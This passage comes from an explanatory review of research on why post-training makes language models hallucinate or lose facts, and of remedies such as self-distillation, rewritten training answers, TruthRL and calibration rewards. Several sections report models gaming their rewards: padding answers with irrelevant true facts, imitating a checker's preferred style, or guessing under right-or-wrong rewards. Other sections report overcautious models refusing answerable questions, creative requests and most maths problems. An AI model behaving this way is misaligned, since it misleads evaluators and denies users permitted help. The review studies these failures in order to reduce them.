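Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first product measures how strongly the update favours country $y$, and the second measures how similar the two places are. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If Milan's similarity to Bergadena is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4. The model gets Milan wrong once Greece's score for it exceeds Italy's. Facts whose correct answer has only a narrow lead should be lost first. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, which a model recalls only some of the time.

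The theory explains the direction of these results better than their size. In the base model, the average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for name-like places and 0.45 for random identifiers, which is not close to zero. In the theory, the total disturbance depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared similarity. A million identifiers should therefore do more damage than 10,000 name-like places, because there are 100 times as many of them and their squared similarity is only about 2.5 times lower, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues claim that the theory predicts the order of the effects, yet with these raw similarity scores it gets the order wrong. The scores may include something that all inputs share, in which case the true difference in similarity is larger.

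They also attribute the damage to "semantic" overlap, although name-like places resemble real ones in spelling as well as in meaning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tests wording and meaning separately, using questions about invented people. Training on unfamiliar people reduced performance by 25.6% on the type of question used in training, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. Performance fell by 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning and different wording. The experiment varied the question, not the name, but it suggests that wording could account for much of the interference.

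Kaplan and colleagues' test also cannot fully rule out the habit explanation because, like the 2024 experiment, it measures lost facts, not willingness to guess. The habit could also be narrow. A model might learn to guess whenever a name looks like that of an obscure town, but it would not learn this from random identifiers. Interference is therefore the best explanation for lost facts, while a learned habit remains a good explanation for invented ones.

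### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still store the fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* offers some evidence of this from an experiment with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions, using half of these familiar people for training and the other half for testing.

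Accuracy on familiar people's birth years was 25.2% when all the training questions about birth years concerned unfamiliar people, and 54.9% when everyone in the training questions was familiar. Accuracy on the other three details fell by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen 2.5 32B lost 74% of its accuracy, in relative terms, on whichever detail was new, even after a single epoch.

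The researchers then tried a remedy called KnownPatch, in which they trained a model on unfamiliar people first and added questions about familiar ones only at the end. When these questions made up 20% of the training data, the model was almost as accurate on the test people as one trained only on familiar people, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. The same questions helped much less when the researchers shuffled them in with the rest. None of them concerned the test people, so the model couldn't have relearned those facts from them. Most of the facts must have remained in the model, which had become worse at retrieving them.

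The researchers think that new facts weaken the model's attention to the name in the question, where attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word's position to another. In their experiments, attention to the name fell as errors rose, and adding familiar people at the end restored both attention and accuracy. They also trained a model with a penalty for changing its attention outputs, and it lost less accuracy. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to the name fell further, so weaker attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

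Zucchet and colleagues disagree more directly. When they fine-tuned their models on facts about new people, attention patterns changed very little, while performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. They reproduced the collapse in a simple network without attention. They conclude that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and seem to store many of a model's facts. Their models had only 44 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

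The quick recovery under KnownPatch does not rule out damage to the stored links. If Greece now scores only slightly higher than Italy as the answer for Milan, the link between Milan and Italy still exists, and a small correction may be enough to make Italy the top answer again.

The timing in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment also differs from that in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where errors fell at first. One likely reason is that Zucchet and colleagues' models saw biographies in both pre-training and fine-tuning, so they had no new question format to learn and no early improvement to offset the damage.

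### Limiting what the model changes

Kaplan and colleagues used their mixture of known and unknown facts to compare several ways of protecting old facts. The table shows how many new facts Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned and its final accuracy on old facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93% early in training.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
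|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT without the new facts | n/a | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects the old facts because it stops the model from learning the new ones. The model still learned to answer in the right format, so this method suits developers who want to change a model's behaviour without teaching it new facts. In two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training all the attention weights still taught them enough new facts to damage the old ones, so the researchers had to train just one of the matrices inside the attention layers.

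Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy, the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr)$$

The penalty is an average over the tokens in each example. Its weight $\lambda$ was 1, and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5 sharpened both distributions before the comparison. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, it limits changes in the model's output rather than in its weights.

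A simplified case shows how a model can learn new facts under such a penalty. Without the temperature, the loss for a one-token answer is lowest when the model gives half of its probability to the training answer and divides the other half as the teacher would. For the earlier question about where Benedict is, suppose the teacher gives 0.1% to Hubbard County, the right answer, and 30% to Louisiana. The loss is then lowest when the model gives them about 50% and 15%. The right answer now ranks first, but the alternatives keep the teacher's ranking. Standard SFT continues to raise the right answer's probability until it is nearly 100%, which requires a larger change to the model.

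Another of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments supports this account. When they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points on old facts. With 76 random tokens, it lost about 10, the same as under standard SFT. The benefit seems to come from preserving the probabilities the model assigns to plausible alternatives.

With self-distillation, performance fell 2 points from its early peak instead of about 15. The small model was still 5 points behind the same model trained without the new facts. For the two larger models, that gap was only 2–3 points, compared with 11–12 under standard SFT.

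### Mixing in known facts

A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. It is standard in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Standard SFT in the table already includes a form of replay, because half of the training facts were known, and it still lost 15 points. Zucchet and colleagues tested replay with biographies of the original people. It reduced the final loss and helped the models recover, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse.

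Which known examples are used, and when, seems to matter. In the KnownPatch experiments, a model lost less accuracy when the training data included some known examples of the same kind of fact. For example, if all the training questions about birth years concern unfamiliar people, adding a few about familiar people helps. But adding known examples at the end worked even when they didn't cover one of the four kinds of detail. Putting as little as 5% of the training data at the end as known examples was enough to improve substantially on the shuffled version.

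KnownPatch takes little work because developers need to identify only a small set of known facts. It is harder to compare with self-distillation, because the KnownPatch experiments used different data and measured only accuracy on old facts. Restoring old facts at the end of training could also weaken the new ones.

Training a model on facts it has seen only occasionally is much safer than training it on new ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 120,000 people who had appeared rarely in its original training data, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that training on new people caused. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that half-known facts make the best training examples.

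### A test with ordinary instructions

Real fine-tuning data rarely consist of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Another model turned the examples that contained facts into test questions, 229 of which concerned facts that Qwen reliably knew. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred Qwen's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval after four epochs. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored about 39%.

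| Training method | Known facts, before → after five epochs | Drop from the peak | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 82.1% → 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% → 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% → 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The drops look worse than the change from start to finish because Kaplan and colleagues measured them all from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the three runs. Standard SFT reached that figure after three epochs, so a developer who stopped then would have kept more facts than either remedy did. But standard SFT scored best on AlpacaEval after four epochs, when its factual accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. The main benefit of both remedies is therefore that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

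The test is also small. Standard SFT and self-distillation finished 13 questions apart, with one run of each, and AlpacaEval scores for the same model varied by a point or two between runs. Still, self-distillation is fairly practical because it worked without new tuning and without sorting the Alpaca data into known and unknown facts.

### Rewriting answers to fit the model

The remedies so far leave the training answers unchanged and change how the model learns from them. *Stick to What You Know* instead removes claims that the base model doesn't know. It compares four ways of doing this, starting with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations.

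FLAME, described earlier, replaces human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. UNIT-cut, an existing method, keeps the human answers but drops claims that the base model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods introduced in the study, starts from the base model's answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and has GPT-4o-mini write a new answer using only the supported claims.

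Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer, which GPT-5-mini splits into claims. GPT-5-mini writes five questions about each claim that depends on factual knowledge, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradictory one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. With Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

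The table shows how the trained models did on biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims are estimates calculated from the published counts and percentages. The last column comes from WildHalu, a test on 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Share supported, WildHalu |
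|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mostly because the model declined about half of the requests. Almost all of the refusals were for people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it looks like the better choice for a developer who wants the model to keep answering.

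FLAME didn't help the 4-billion-parameter model at all, although its SFT stage had made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more accurate. That stage trains on the base model's own answers, which can contain errors, and the training may reinforce them. The smaller model probably makes more of these errors.

Accuracy on biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4% with Recall Rewrite on a score that treats a refusal as a fully accurate answer. This overstates the improvement in what the model writes, because just over half of its responses were refusals.

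UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, shows the downside of this caution more clearly. The table's percentages for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Type of unanswerable question | Refused when unanswerable, ordinary SFT → Recall Rewrite | Refused when answerable, ordinary SFT → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
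| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real questions with invented words | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more often overall and roughly doubled its refusals of answerable questions. The share of correct decisions about whether to answer fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on questions with false premises, but rose by about three or four points on the other two types. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which doesn't depend on knowing facts. Its average score on four general tests was only 0.9 points lower than with ordinary SFT.

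Preparing the data takes a lot of work because every factual claim needs five questions, ten answers from the base model and a check of each answer. Developers would also have to repeat the process for every new base model, because each model gets different facts right. The researchers consider Recall Rewrite more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for large training sets.

Later stages of post-training may achieve some of the same gains without Recall Rewrite. The researchers applied Recall Rewrite to the base model of OLMo 3 7B and compared the result with the official version, which went through SFT, DPO and RLVR on different data. On WildHalu, 82.7% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were supported, compared with 78.5% of the official model's. On biographies, the official model had the higher share, 51.8% compared with 47.3%, and made about 1,100 more supported claims despite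 refusing more requests. The researchers didn't test whether combining rewritten answers with these later stages would improve accuracy further.

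## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and rewards for admitting ignorance

Many models released since late 2024 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores only the final answer. RLVR made models much better at mathematics and code. But OpenAI's system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, reported that both made more false claims about people than the older o1 on a test called PersonQA. The next month, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

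### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* found a similar problem in two open reasoning models. On six sets of prompts that call for long answers, web sources supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. For QwQ-32B and its direct-answering counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%. QwQ made more correct claims per answer than Qwen (27 compared with 22), but R1 made fewer than V3 (27 compared with 31). A judge model still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's to Qwen's 68% of the time, so evaluating these models by preference alone would have missed the problem.

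Other evidence favours reasoning. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning. The claim comes from the product's developer, but it agrees with tests by Calderon and colleagues, in which models recalled more of their stored facts when they reasoned first.

Both findings could be right. Calderon and colleagues tested the same models with and without reasoning, whereas R1 and V3 also differ in their training. Reasoning may help a model find a fact, while RLVR makes it more willing to answer when it hasn't found one. Reasoning models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions.

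Testing the same model before and after training shows more clearly what the reward does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions as a baseline for their own method. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Across four sets of questions, right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. The model declined about 15% of the questions before training and none afterwards, so in net terms about five of every 15 abstentions became right answers and ten became wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 7B changed in much the same way. Because the training used factual questions, these results don't show what happens when developers reward only mathematics and code.

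### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that such guessing is to be expected when tests give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits ignorance scores 60, while the one that guesses ranks higher because it gives, on average, 68 correct answers and 32 false ones. Simple RLVR uses this scoring as its training reward.

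Under the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, a confidence threshold of $t = 0.75$ makes each error cost 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$$

so the model should give it. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the model does better to abstain. The guessing model in the example above now scores 68 − 96 = −28, while the honest one still scores 60. The paper itself lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds.

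Earlier hallucination tests also penalised errors, but most did not state the size of the penalty in the instructions. Without that information, a model that often abstains does best under a large penalty, and one that rarely abstains does best under a small one. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can adapt to different penalties. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties added to popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of programming, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the many others that reward guessing. Even WildBench, the only benchmark they examined that can give credit for abstaining, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

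The biggest difficulty is that the rule works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models are often overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right. With a threshold of 75%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The score would reveal its overconfidence, but the instruction alone wouldn't correct it.

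The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies between users. At a threshold of 90%, a model that answers everything and is right 85% of the time averages −0.5 per question, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores 0. Most people would find the first model more useful. The scheme also treats every error alike and gives no partial credit for an answer such as "sometime in autumn" or a biography with one wrong date.

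Finally, the paper doesn't test whether benchmark scoring is what keeps hallucination rates high. The incentive is real, but OpenAI resisted it with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered two percentage points fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini, a loss small enough that a developer may be willing to accept it.

### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer may also teach a model the false statements in its own reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate this with a model that reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Rewarding that answer makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

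They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes several responses to each question, and a response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to that question. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one.

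Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models of up to 30 billion parameters on 3,609 questions. In one experiment, the questions came from TriviaQA. In the other, they came from QuALITY, a reading test, and the models first trained on the articles and stories that the questions were about. GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false statement from the reasoning behind a correct answer and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. The researchers gave this question to eight checkpoints saved during training and to the starting model. Their memorisation score for a false statement $h$ is

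$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the false statement, $T$ is the final checkpoint, and $a$ is 1 if a checkpoint selects that statement and 0 otherwise. If a model did not select the statement before training on it but selected it at three of the next six checkpoints, the score is 0.5.

After training on these false statements, models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training data. Whether the model had retracted the statement made almost no difference on TriviaQA, where the gap was at most 0.18 points for any of the six models. This makes sense because GRPO gives the false sentence and its retraction the same advantage.

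Harder questions generally led to more memorisation, which may be because the formula gives a correct response a larger advantage when few others are correct. If one response in eight is correct, earning 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.65, whereas if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38. Any false statements in the single correct response are therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly.

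The multiple-choice questions are a limited test because, as Atmakuru and Goyal point out, choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as volunteering it. The other options were apparently false too, so even a model that knew where Everest is would have had to pick a wrong location. The researchers therefore replaced one option with "none of the above", which models chose less often after training on the false statement, by 7.23 points on average. The researchers also measured the probability of the statements given the original question, which rose sharply after the relevant update and stayed high. Together, these checks are fairly convincing evidence that the models memorised something, but they don't show how often users would encounter it.

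The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. The models never trained on the questions behind the 0.17-point figure, so practice with the subject could account for some of the difference. Comparing rewarded and penalised responses to the same question would be a better test. Overall, the training improved accuracy on new questions, by an average of 3.2 points for TriviaQA and 8.9 for QuALITY over two passes through the data.

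A small KL penalty reduced memorisation by only about half a point. Checking every sentence of the reasoning is another option, but it would take a lot of resources, and penalising false statements that the model later retracts might reduce the model's exploration of ideas. Wei and colleagues added a reward for reasoning quality to their method. In the best case, this raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but slightly worsened the final answers.

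### What each reward says about guessing

Most of the remedies change what a model earns for a right answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". Call these rewards $r$, $w$ and $a$. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above

$$p^* = \frac{a - w}{r - w}$$

The table applies this formula to the main proposals.

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if confidence is above |
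|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| TruthRL, with a bonus for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Kalai and colleagues, $t = 0.75$ | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Binary retrieval check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Wei and colleagues recommend TruthRL, which gives abstaining a higher reward than answering wrongly. If a GRPO group contains two responses to the same question, one wrong and the other "I don't know", and both receive a reward of −1, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing. If abstaining receives 0 instead, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In a larger group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model should decline, because training can infer this from the model's own responses.

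Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents in the prompt. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
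| Repeated DPO, best round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| RL, +1 if right and −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

DPO barely reduced errors when it used a fixed set of preference pairs. Collecting new pairs from the updated model after each round helped a lot, and after the third round the model gave as many right answers as one trained with TruthRL. But it also gave far more wrong answers, and after a fourth round its error rate went back up to 42.8%.

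Wei and colleagues rank the methods by right answers minus wrong ones. TruthRL is trained to maximize the same score, so it was likely to do well. Compared with TruthRL, the plain right-or-wrong reward produced almost eight points more right answers but also 29 points more wrong ones. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one, which seems a safe assumption for most factual questions.

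The version of TruthRL with a bonus for abstaining indirectly tests Kalai and colleagues' proposal. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 have the same effect as 1, 0 and −3, the scoring for a 75% confidence threshold. On CRAG, this version got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong, compared with 56.6% and 19.4% for standard TruthRL. Deducting three points per error gives it a score of 3.1 per 100 questions, compared with −1.6 for standard TruthRL. Wei and colleagues prefer the standard version, which scores higher when deducting only one point per error. The result suggests that developers can adjust a model's caution through the reward, although the trained model doesn't adapt its caution to a threshold in the prompt.

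### Checking whole answers against web pages

TruthRL needs a reference answer for each question, which isn't practical for a long explanation or a biography. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares the response with web pages instead. The researchers saved up to ten relevant pages for each training prompt. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the response against the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, so a biography with one false claim gets the same reward as one with ten. This reward is much less detailed than RLFH's claim-by-claim feedback, but computing it is two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

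With this reward alone, a model would score highest by saying "I don't know" unless it was certain, which is why the table gives a threshold of 100%. The KL penalty prevents this. At the optimum of the penalised objective, right answers and abstentions stay as likely relative to each other as they were in the original model, while wrong answers become rarer. The objective therefore gives a model no incentive to start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

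Chen and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B. One was VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and measures the share that web sources support. They also used VeriScore to choose the examples for SFT and the pairs for DPO.

| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
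| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| RL, binary retrieval check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

In the overall quality row, rewarding whatever a judge model preferred made long answers less accurate. The binary check gave the best accuracy and barely lowered the AlpacaEval score.

On PopQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. That is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms, though the paper's abstract gives it as "44.4% fewer" incorrect answers. Right answers fell by about two points, to 18%, because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, about the same as before training, so it had not lost the facts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell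 from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Earlier methods such as Mask-DPO had removed many more true claims along with the false ones.

The lack of side effects may be slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if a score on any of ten general tests dropped by more than 10%, then used the same tests to show that the model had kept its abilities. This rule evidently did not protect every run equally, since the model trained on VeriScore scored 23% lower than the original model on AlpacaEval.

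Because the check looks only for contradictions, it also misses false claims that none of the saved pages covers, such as claims about obscure people. The results on biographies and PopQA suggest that the model still learned some general caution about such facts, since a yes-or-no reward could hardly have taught it the facts themselves.

### Padding with irrelevant facts

Rewards based on the share of correct claims create a different incentive, which is to pad answers with correct but irrelevant facts. Early in the work on *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A factuality checker would rate this answer highly even though most of it doesn't answer the question.

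Their solution is a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third part adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the new answer to one from the original model. Checking an answer's claims against the web originally took about two minutes, too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds.

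They first used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B to reason about factual questions, then applied either DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is against the original model's answers.

| Training | Share right | Right claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
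| GRPO, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three parts | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version that rewarded accuracy and detail had the highest number and share of correct claims but the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. Adding a reward for relevance solved most of this problem, though it returned when the researchers gave detail ten times as much weight. Even then, the model's answers contained 17 unsupported claims on average, down from 22 before training.

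Much of GRPO's lead over DPO in win rate comes from its reward, although the paper presents the lead as an advantage of online reinforcement learning. With accuracy as its only reward, GRPO won 43.5% of comparisons, about six points more than DPO, which was trained on pairs chosen for accuracy. Adding relevance to the reward raised GRPO's win rate by another 11 points. The DPO model had no equivalent signal, such as the ordinary preference pairs that helped FLAME.

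The studies also differ on how much accuracy online training adds. Here DPO and GRPO finished within two points of each other when both were trained for accuracy alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where DPO and reinforcement learning also used the same VeriScore signal, the share of false claims in long answers fell to 53.4% with DPO and 40.6% with reinforcement learning. The models and prompts were different, and only the Llama model had already been trained in factual reasoning through SFT, which may have helped DPO. DPO also did far worse than reinforcement learning in the TruthRL comparison, so on balance the evidence favours online training.

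Chen and colleagues criticize VeriScore for making answers vague and less helpful, but this applies mainly to VeriScore used alone. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the relevance part of the reward kept the win rate above 50%. The binary check is simpler because it doesn't need this part, but neither study directly compares the two complete methods. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also has no human evaluation, so its win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

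### Short answers and needless refusals

A model can avoid contradictions by saying very little. When Chen and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001 in one experiment, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate fell. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The right setting seems to depend on the model, because their main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without the same problem.

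Other versions of the check failed. When the checker gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the model learned to write in the style the checker rated highly. When the reward was the share of claims that no page contradicted, the model made true but less relevant claims. Giving no partial credit seems to help because a change of style or an extra true sentence can't compensate for an error.

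The simplest way for a model to avoid mistakes is to refuse to answer. Wei and colleagues tried TruthRL with a simple rule-based program in place of the usual grading model. The trained model got only 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong, but the published scores imply that it declined about 96% and got practically none right. The program probably marked many correct answers as wrong because their wording differed from the reference. If the program accepts only a third of a model's correct answers, even an answer that is certainly right has an expected reward of −0.33, so the model gets a higher reward by saying "I don't know".

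SFT can cause needless refusals too. R-Tuning, an earlier method, finds questions that a model can't answer, changes their training answers to "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. Wei and colleagues identified these questions by sampling 256 responses to each one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. It had presumably learned from its own successes and failures when to abstain, while the R-Tuning model had mostly learned to say "I don't know".

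TruthRL declined to answer 84.5% of the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly. The models trained by SFT or with the right-or-wrong reward gave incorrect answers to nearly all of them.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also admit doubt without declining to answer. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

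$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is.

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.24 if it reports 95%. Simple RLVR would give it 0.6 in both cases. With honest confidence, the expected reward works out to $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

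Because $p^2$ is never negative, the model also has no incentive to decline a question if declining earns 0. Wei and colleagues point out that confidence-based methods in general still produce false answers for this reason. This matters less if users see the model's confidence, or if software hides answers below a chosen confidence level. A hospital could then require 95% and a pub quiz team 30%, using the same model. TruthRL, by contrast, fixes the level of caution during training.

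Stated confidence is harder to use in long answers. If a biography with 30 claims has a single confidence figure, the reader can't tell which date to check, but a figure after every claim would make the biography tiresome to read. Stated confidence also helps only if people pay attention to it. Wei and colleagues see the two kinds of reward as complementary, since one affects how confidently a model answers and the other affects whether it answers.

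## Whether the gains survive further training and real conversations

Developers usually keep updating a model after it has become an assistant, and other companies fine-tune it further to suit a task or give it a personality. Most tests consist of single neutral questions, whereas users mention what they believe and how they feel, and ask follow-up questions. Any of this could undo some of the gains from post-training.

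### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want chatbots to sound friendly, and some sell them as companions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, tests how training for warmth affects accuracy. A revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

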